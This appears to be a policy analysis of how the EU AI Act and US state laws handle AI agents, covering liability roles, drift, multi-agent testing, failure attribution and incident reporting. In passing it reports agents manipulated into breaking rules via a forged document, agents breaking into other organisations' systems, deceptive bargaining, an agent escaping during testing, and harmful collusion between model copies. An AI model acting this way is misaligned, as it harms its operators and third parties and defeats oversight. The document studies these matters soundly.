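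Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the division between provider and deployer breaks down for agents. In their example, a company takes a freely available model, adds software that lets it act in a loop, and connects it to a live database. They find no clear rule on who is liable for the result. The Act's roles are easier to assign here than they suggest, because the company is both provider and deployer, like an employer that builds its own ranking tool.

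The roles are less clear when nobody builds the combination as a product. Suppose the newspaper bought the shop agent and an office manager connected it to the staff calendar and the expenses system through a settings menu. The agent could then do things that Andon Labs had never tested. But under Article 25, a customer becomes a provider only by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The newspaper would have done none of these, so it would remain a deployer of a system that is not high-risk, and neither company would have to assess the new combination.

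Tool makers mostly fall outside these roles, even though what an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. Gardhouse and colleagues say this may be the most difficult part of the supply chain. Providers of high-risk systems must have written contracts with their suppliers, and the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, but the requirement does not cover agents outside the high-risk class.

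Information may also fail to reach the companies that need it. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a customer that modifies a system to inform the original provider. A developer that offers its system over the internet to thousands of customers may be unable to see what they do with it. He also points to an unresolved conflict within Article 25. It has an exemption for providers that have ruled out high-risk uses, but the separate duty on suppliers to agree terms has no such exemption. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25, where it could settle this.

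### When does a change create a new system?

The rules on substantial modification apply only to high-risk systems, so they would not affect the shop agent. They would affect the hiring vendor if it turned its ranking tool into an agent that also interviewed candidates by chat, booked meetings and wrote rejection emails.

For changes that the provider did not plan for, Schnurr adds a practical test, taken from the EU's general guide to product rules, of whether the change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. He says that new tools, extra data sources, agent software and revised instructions can do this. Access to recruiters' calendars probably would not. A web search that let the agent look up applicants' social media accounts probably would, because the agent could then learn about their religion or health and the vendor's bias tests would no longer cover what it sees.

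In Schnurr's example, a retailer reconfigures a hiring tool to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. He considers this likely to be a substantial modification. He finds it harder to say whether it would be one if the retailer only extended the tool from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies. The purpose would still be recruitment, but the original assessment covered only entry-level jobs.

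Providers partly control whether a later change requires a new assessment, because they decide how much the first one covers. A vendor that tests its agent with twenty tools can add any of them later without starting again, while one that tests only three spends less at first but more later if it adds others. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from fewer repeat assessments. But he also suggests a safeguard that would burden them, a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial change.

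Learning raises a different problem, because the system can change without an update. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined and documented them in advance. This works for a tool that adjusts its scores within known limits, but is harder to apply to an agent that keeps notes and reads a growing record of conversations. The newspaper agent's behaviour changed considerably within days, although nobody had retrained the model. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have failed because its conversation record filled up and the model lost track of its goals.

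Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so a hiring agent that became more lenient after a thousand conversations could break the rules even if such drift did not count as a modification. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents whose drift cannot be traced do not currently meet the Act's requirements. Bristows, a law firm, advises companies to have a written procedure for deciding when a detected change crosses the legal threshold. This assumes the company can detect the change. To detect drift in the hiring agent, the vendor could run the same test CVs every week, both with a fresh record and with the accumulated one, and compare the results.

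### A poor fit, or a demanding law?

Gardhouse and colleagues draw three broader criticisms from cases like these. First, the Act regulates individual models and systems and assumes that someone can identify each one's risks before sale. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings and permissions, so they can grow without any increase in legal duties. Second, responsibility is spread over "many hands", and no company sees the whole. Third, authorities get much of their information before release or in periodic reports, so it may be out of date by the time an agent causes harm. CERNAI (2026), a policy brief from the University of Pavia, likewise argues that agents are difficult to fit into a risk assessment built around an intended purpose.

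The first criticism is right about classification but less convincing about the assessment. An assessor who applied Article 9 to a high-risk agent would have to examine its tools and instructions as well as its model, and consider what happens when 70 people try to persuade it to break its rules. Article 9 does not apply to the shop agent because selling snacks is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a defender of the Act can fairly say that a loss as small as a PlayStation does not call for EU regulation.

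The point about outdated information is stronger. Monitoring data stays mainly with providers unless a serious incident occurs or an authority requests it, and six months can pass between updates to a Model Report. The newspaper's agent was strict at first but bankrupt about a week later. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have ongoing information about how agents behave, which would require many more technical staff than the AI Office has.

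*AI Agents Under EU Law* starts from many of the same difficulties but argues that the structural criticism overlooks how compliance works in practice, including the draft technical standards and the other EU laws that apply at the same time. It sets out twelve steps for providers, based on a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Under this approach, an agent that screens CVs comes under the full high-risk rules, while one with the same architecture that summarises meetings has only transparency duties under the Act.

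The two papers disagree most clearly about the law's effect. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a rule that does not fit the technology lets risks through. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the requirements already apply and that some agents cannot yet meet them. Both can be right because they mostly describe different agents. The law effectively keeps a hiring agent with untraceable drift off the market, but it requires very little of a shop agent or coding agent with the same fault.

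The inventory would also have improved the shop. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends enforcing limits on an agent's permissions outside the language model. At the newspaper, the second version of the agent could place single orders of up to $80 without approval. If the payment software enforces such a limit, a forged document cannot lead the agent to exceed it. Prices had no such limit. A minimum price in the checkout software would have stopped the free-for-all, whatever the agent was told about its board. However, the inventory goes out of date whenever a customer connects another tool.

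Gardhouse and colleagues mention another way to avoid classifying each agent. Laws in California and New York base their strictest duties on who the developer is, so large developers have obligations whatever their models are for. But a small company can build a powerful agent on someone else's model. Andon Labs, a start-up, would probably fall outside both laws.

### Linked modules as one system

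The European Commission's draft guidelines address one part of the criticism. Without a rule on modular products, a vendor could split its hiring agent into four parts that extract text from CVs, summarise it, score it and write the emails, then argue that most of the parts are exempt because they do only preparatory work. Under the draft, if the parts' joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system". The draft also explicitly applies this rule to agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

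A part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence the decision. The component that extracts text from CVs supplies everything the ranking depends on, so the vendor might not be able to exempt it even by selling it separately. Pinsent Masons quotes a lawyer, Horion, who welcomes the rule because it prevents companies from artificially dividing systems to avoid the high-risk class.

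Project Vend shows why it makes sense to assess such agents together. A test of the chief executive agent alone might have shown that it could set sensible targets and refuse bad deals. It approved most of the requests it received only when it was paired with the shop agent, and the two sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence".

The rule is not final. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gave 23 July as the end of the consultation. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but no final text appears to be available yet. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

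The draft also covers only classification. Under it, four modules from four suppliers can count as one high-risk system, but it does not specify which supplier is the provider. The provider is easy to identify if one vendor sells the whole package, but an employer that connects modules from different vendors may have become the provider without realising it.

Schnurr's hospital example shows a further limit. Four vendors supply systems that estimate a patient's surgical risk, advise on anaesthetic doses, warn of complications on the ward and help manage beds. Each system has passed its own assessment. The first vendor then recalibrates its risk score on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned for this update, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia and warning systems take the risk score as an input, and the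 new scores may fall outside the range their vendors tested. The warning system could start missing patients in danger even though nobody has changed it.

Classifying the four as one system would change little, because they are already high-risk. The hospital needs someone to test the chain after each update, but the draft does not assign that task to anyone. The draft also covers neither combinations that serve no listed purpose, such as the three agents in the shop, nor agents of separate companies that only interact in a market.

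### Should autonomy itself make a system high-risk?

One proposed remedy is to classify agents by how independently they act, whatever their purpose. Staes-Polet (2025) gives some of the reasoning for this in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk for The Future Society, a policy organisation. He describes agents as general-purpose models with added software, and argues that their two main features, autonomy and the ability to act on the world, create new routes to harm.

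The best evidence for a trigger based on autonomy comes from computer security. In the 2026 incidents, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Annex III lists neither hacking exercises nor ordinary programming, although a coding agent may change a company's software and run it with little supervision. An autonomy trigger would cover these agents before an accident happened.

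The Act's rules on systemic risk take some account of autonomy. They cover much of the danger in the security cases, but they apply only to the model. The start-up that connects such a model to a customer's servers has no equivalent duty to test the finished agent.

The Commission could not classify all highly autonomous systems as high-risk by itself. It can add uses to Annex III, and autonomy is one of the factors it considers, but Article 7 requires new uses to fall within the eight existing areas, such as employment or law enforcement. Covering all highly autonomous systems would require a new law, soon after legislators postponed and simplified the current one.

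Osmond and Jego object to measuring autonomy by degrees. They argue that a system becomes an agent when its software gives a model access to tools and lets it act, observe the result and act again. By this definition, a small, old model that can rewrite a database is more of an agent than the most advanced model that only writes text. They warn that a law aimed at the top levels of an autonomy scale would give a safe harbour to systems just below those levels, which may already plan and carry out long series of actions.

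The warning about safe harbours is convincing. A provider could add a confirmation button and claim a lower level of autonomy without changing anything of substance, because users would soon click without reading. But Osmond and Jego's own dividing line would include every assistant that checks a calendar, proposes a time and tries again. Degrees of autonomy also do exist in practice, since the newspaper's first agent needed approval for every purchase and the second could spend up to $80 at a time.

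That comparison also suggests that autonomy alone is a poor measure of risk. The version with less freedom to buy ran up the $1,000 debt, while the version with more freedom resisted for longer. The second version also had a better model, so the comparison does not show that autonomy is harmless, but an authority could not have ranked the two by risk by counting approvals.

A narrower trigger would combine autonomy with what the agent can do, such as move large sums, change records that other people rely on, or run code on systems its operator does not own. The inventory in *AI Agents Under EU Law* would supply most of the information needed. Legislators would have to set the limits, and customers would have to recheck an agent against them whenever they gave it a new tool. The trigger would cover a coding agent with access to a hospital's servers but not the shop agent with its $80 limit.

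## Proposals to assess interactions between providers' systems

Even if an agent's capabilities triggered an assessment, the assessment would cover one agent at a time. For example, a company might authorise a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers in an online marketplace. While the agent bargains with a supplier's agent over several days, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The supplier's agent behaved normally, and the supplier may already have shipped the servers.

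The example comes from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government. The institute's 2025 report covered only agents that one organisation controls. The new report adds shared environments with agreed rules, such as a marketplace, and the open internet, where agents encounter unfamiliar agents and nobody sets common rules. A company can misjudge which setting it is in. If it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company has a multi-agent system that it only partly controls.

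### Where the information goes missing

According to Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft AI, a provider cannot test its agent before release with every system it might interact with, and cannot document behaviour that appears only when the agent interacts with systems the provider does not control. Nugteren adds that a company buying an agent to work with its existing automated systems has no standard way to specify how the agent should coordinate with them and what it should log, or to check afterwards whether it did so.

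After release, each provider analyses its own system's interactions. In the server purchase, the buyer's provider could see that the agent relied on an old limit, the supplier's provider would see an ordinary sale, and the marketplace would see a dispute. If the same thing happened to fifty other buyers, none of the three would necessarily notice a pattern.

Incident reporting also splits information between authorities. In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk reports serious incidents to the AI Office, while the provider of a high-risk system reports to a national authority. An incident that involves both a model's tendencies and a product's settings therefore produces two reports, and each company can describe only what its own logs contain. Nugteren adds that the draft EU guidelines on incident reporting give users and researchers no way to submit what they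 notice, although they may be the first to see a pattern across several companies' products.

### Finding the agent at fault

Incident reporting relies on someone being able to work out which system failed. The main evidence that this is difficult is *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), the study that Nugteren cites. They collected 184 failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three annotators each spent between 23 and 31 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best automated method found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

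Nugteren concludes that if attribution is this hard with full access to the logs, providers cannot diagnose such failures alone. But *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. It estimates that at least 21% of the cases cannot be settled reliably without this missing information. Chen and colleagues then recorded 220 new failures with complete traces. With all of this information, a method that could search the trace identified the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the responsible step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

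This correction makes the 2025 figures more relevant to separate companies, because an investigator with only one company's logs is missing much the same information. It also suggests that better access to records would help considerably.

Methods have improved too. *DeFA* (2026) introduces a method that maps which steps relied on which earlier information. On the 2025 data, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. In the longest logs, which had 33 to 130 steps, it identified the right step 17.2% of the time. A negotiation that lasts several days could easily take more than 130 steps.

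*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compares eight methods for identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure, using 1,228 failed runs. The paper's own method examines the points where one agent uses another's output, to distinguish an agent that misreads correct information from one that passes on an existing error. It performed best overall, averaging 66.8% accuracy for the agent and 57.6% for the step. However, in two sets of runs from the same kind of agent team, it found the step in 80.9% of runs in one set and 31.0% in the other.

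The easier set comes from a newer collection, which *ReCast* (2026) describes. The collection's creators took successful runs and made each one fail by inserting a single error, which gives every failure one known cause. The failures in the harder set arose naturally, as real incidents would, so 31.0% is probably the better guide to an investigation.

Experts can also disagree about who is at fault, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a set of test cases that accepts several expert answers. Suppose one company's agent sends a wrong delivery date and another company's agent, whose job is to check dates, misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first company is at fault because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues blame the second because the mistake could still have been corrected until the check failed. Better software cannot settle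 this disagreement, so legislators or the companies' contracts would have to determine who is responsible for an error that someone else should have caught.

### Interaction scenarios in each provider's risk assessment

Nugteren proposes that the European Commission require providers to consider foreseeable interactions in their testing. Providers would examine how a system behaves under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions, and alongside systems that pursue other goals. They would also have to state openly if they had done no such tests. The Commission could do much of this through guidelines and requests for technical standards, without a new law.

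Providers could not test every combination. With *n* agents, the numbers of pairs and triples are

pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6

so 50 agents form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Whenever one provider updates its agent, 49 pairs and 1,176 triples need new tests. If each agent also has ten common configurations, there are 122,500 pairs.

Random sampling helps find common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If 1% of the triples behave badly, 300 randomly chosen tests have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many triples there are. But if only one of the 19,600 triples is dangerous, 300 tests have a 1.5% chance of including it.

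An approach that needs fewer tests is to run every agent against a fixed set of artificial partners, each with a known type of behaviour. With ten partners, 50 agents need 500 tests, and updating one agent requires ten more. If the set included a rival with a constant price and another that quickly matched every cut, the tests would show that a headphone shop's agent undercuts only the first. Testing the booksellers' programs against a rival that always charged 27% more than they did would have revealed the missing price cap.

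These tests find only the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to include, and Reid and colleagues warn that simulated partners depend heavily on their designers' assumptions. The provider also needs to know what counts as a failure. An agent that declines to start a price war may not break any rule, so regulators would have to decide whether a provider must change it and how it should behave instead.

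### Test environments that several providers share

A shared test environment would replace some of the artificial partners with real ones. Several companies would place their agents in a copy of the marketplace, run them together for a long time, and share the results. Some failures, such as deceptive bargaining, appear only when agents have different goals, and a single company would struggle to reproduce those differences with copies of its own product.

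The operator of a marketplace is best placed to organise the tests, because it can make participation a condition of entry. It could also test faults that cross company boundaries. In the server purchase, for example, testers could lower the buyer's limit halfway through the negotiation and see whether the deal still closed. Reid and colleagues report that several initiatives to build environments for such tests have begun, including work by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, unrelated to NIST's pilot of the same name). They consider how to host independent companies' agents an open research problem.

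Competitors may be unwilling to take part in such tests. A company that watched a rival's purchasing agent bargain for a week could learn the highest price the agent will accept. Companies that pooled information about their pricing agents could also breach competition law, which the tests would partly be meant to support. An independent operator could reduce both problems by keeping the test recordings and giving each company only the results for its own agent.

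The results would also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for the same few slots, and those agents have adapted their strategies. The operator would have to repeat the tests as the population changed, and the open internet has no operator to do so.

### Identifiers and signed logs

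Nugteren wants European standards bodies to develop verifiable identifiers for agents and common rules for logging. An agent would show who is responsible for it before it made a deal, and the companies on both sides would keep records detailed enough to reconstruct what happened.

Reid and colleagues describe a scheme for shared environments in which each company signs the log of its own agents' actions. The company makes this cryptographic signature with a secret key, but others can verify it without that key. The signature shows that the company committed itself to that version of events and could not change it later without detection, but it does not prove that the logged action took place. In the server purchase, the signed logs would show when the company lowered its limit and when its agent last checked it.

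Such records would address the main weakness in the attribution research, which is missing inputs. They would help less with harm that involves no exchange between agents. For example, two shops can keep prices high by watching each other's websites, and ten employers can reject the same applicant using tools that never communicate with each other.

A more basic problem is that no widely trusted organisation issues digital identities to agents, although the technical standards for them are mature. Commercial platforms can identify the agents they host, but they have little reason to identify those that people run on their own computers. An agent without a fixed identity can cheat one partner and approach the next under another name. Reid and colleagues compare the situation with that of secure websites before Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates automatically and became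 almost universal.

Cancelling an identity is also hard, because without a central service that everyone consults, there is no reliable way to announce that the identity is no longer valid. Current systems therefore let identities expire quickly, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months. The tools that agents can connect to would need identification as well. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of such tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An investigator who traces a fault to an apparently AI-written tool may find that no person ever reviewed it.

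### Incident data in one place

A central authority could see patterns too rare for any one provider to notice. Suppose twenty providers each handle 1,000 deals a month, and one deal in 5,000 goes wrong in the same way. Each provider sees a case about every five months and may treat it as a fluke. An authority that received all the reports would see about four a month.

For the EU, Nugteren proposes guidance on joint investigations specifying when providers must cooperate, what information they must share, and what the AI Office does when an incident crosses borders. She also wants users and researchers to be able to report suspected cases. The complaint channels the AI Office has opened could partly serve this purpose. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplace operators could go further and require members to report incidents.

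Pooling reports helps only if providers file them and the authority can match those about the same event. Overcharging headphone customers would not obviously count as a serious incident under the Act, so no provider would have to report the pricing agents. A lower threshold would bring in more cases, but it would also send many trivial ones to an enforcement unit of 36 people. Companies would also worry about confidentiality, since a useful report may describe a partner's product as well as their own. Without common identifiers, the authority might count one failed deal as two incidents because both sides reported it.

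### Duties on the developer

Another option is to regulate companies based on their own characteristics, such as their revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

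These laws cover what a developer does inside its own company, whereas lawyers disagree about whether the EU Act covers an agent that escapes during testing. If a developer's models tend to cooperate with copies of themselves in harmful ways, the developer's framework is a natural place to address this, whichever products use the models.

They are less suited to harm that arises from interactions between different companies' systems. Each developer still reports on its own models, and neither law requires two developers to examine what their models do together. The threshold for harm is also very high. California's law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Slightly inflated prices across a thousand marketplaces would fall far short of that. The laws therefore do little about the "many hands" problem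 that Gardhouse and colleagues describe.

### Guidance for agents so far

Official and expert bodies have begun to write guidance for agents, most of it for an organisation that runs its own.

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote industry standards and open protocols that let agents work together securely. The aim includes agents from different companies, but the work is at an early stage. A concept paper from the same month on identifying agents and controlling their access is mostly about agents on a company's own systems. NIST's November report on incident management is broader. Besides information sharing and clearer responsibilities, the agency plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to work on collecting evidence. These would help after a failure between two companies' agents, although NIST's announcement does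 not specifically mention that case.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and inform users. Nugteren notes that the framework recognises how one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. A February 2026 profile from the University of California, Berkeley, also recognises that agents create accountability problems beyond a single organisation's risk management. Reid and colleagues cite its advice to treat every outside agent as untrusted until it has proved its identity and permissions. This is a sensible defence for each company, but it does not involve companies assessing their systems jointly.

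| Guidance | Does it address agents of separate operators? |
|---|---|
| NIST's agent standards initiative | Yes, as an aim |
| NIST's incident management report | Partly, through shared information and responsibilities |
| Singapore's framework | Mostly one operator's agents, with a warning about errors that spread |
| Berkeley's profile | Mostly one operator's agents, with advice on outside agents |
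| Gradient Institute's 2026 report | Yes, in detail |

All of this is voluntary. The Gradient Institute's report identifies gaps that companies cannot close themselves but makes no policy recommendations.

### The case for assessing individual systems first

The best argument for keeping individual assessment as the base is that someone can be held responsible for meeting it. In the server purchase, the fault lay in how one company's agent checked its spending limit. A tester who lowered the limit halfway through a simulated negotiation would have found the fault without the supplier's agent, and the company could have fixed it.

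A company also needs to know whether its product is legal before selling it. Suppose a pricing agent passes an assessment in March that covers its interactions with all its rivals. In April, a competitor updates its agent, and the two agents begin to push prices up. If legality depended on how the agents behaved together, the first company's product could become unlawful even though the company had changed nothing. The company might be unable to find out why, because the cause would be in a competitor's software.

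Tests of individual systems can also be repeated. An authority that doubts a hiring vendor's bias test can run the same CVs through the same version of the tool, but it could not recreate a past market of 50 agents that have since been updated. The attribution research shows that a penalty would rest on weak evidence if it depended on finding the decisive step in a long joint log.

There is some evidence that the quality of individual agents matters a great deal. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain of three agents that planned, carried out and checked a task. A bad plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In another study they cite, by Cemri and colleagues, poor coordination between agents caused only about a third of failures in multi-agent systems. The agents in these studies were cooperating,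 so the proportions may differ when agents belong to competitors.

This argument is strong against replacing individual assessment but weaker against adding to it. Testing one product with a fixed set of artificial partners is repeatable, and a named company is responsible for the product, so such a test could become part of the existing procedure. Market-wide monitoring could not be added in the same way, because no single provider sees the whole market.

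### The comparison with aviation

Aviation has long separated the assessment of individual products from the management of their interactions. An authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of each aircraft type without testing it against every other type it might meet. Air traffic controllers then keep aircraft apart in flight. Similarly, the AI Act could continue to require assessments of individual products while a separate body monitored how they interact.

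Several features of aviation make this separation possible, and most of the proposals for agents have a counterpart among them. Aircraft carry transponders that identify them to controllers. Large airliners also have collision-avoidance units, and when two aircraft come too close, the units exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Engineers can test each unit against the common protocol instead of against every other aircraft. Flight recorders preserve the evidence, and independent investigators examine accidents whichever company was involved.

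Certified parts can still fail when they interact. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. The collision-avoidance unit on one aircraft told its crew to climb, but the controller had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The other crew followed their own unit and also descended. International rules had not made clear enough which instruction took priority, and regulators later clarified that crews should follow the unit.

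The comparison with air traffic control fails in several ways. A controller knows which aircraft are in the area and can refuse entry, but anyone with an internet connection can start an agent. A shop may profit when its agent and a rival's keep prices high, whereas no airline benefits from a collision. Controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, but nobody has agreed how many employers may reject the same applicant before the pattern counts as harm. Developers also replace the models behind agents within months, while an aircraft design may stay in service for decades.

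Marketplaces and payment networks come closest to having a controller, because agents must go through them to trade. Their operators can check identities, delay large transactions and suspend agents that behave alike in suspicious ways, much as stock exchanges pause trading. But a failure that spreads across several platforms needs a joint response, and Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan one. An operator that suspended all agents to contain a failure might also be liable for its members' lost business.
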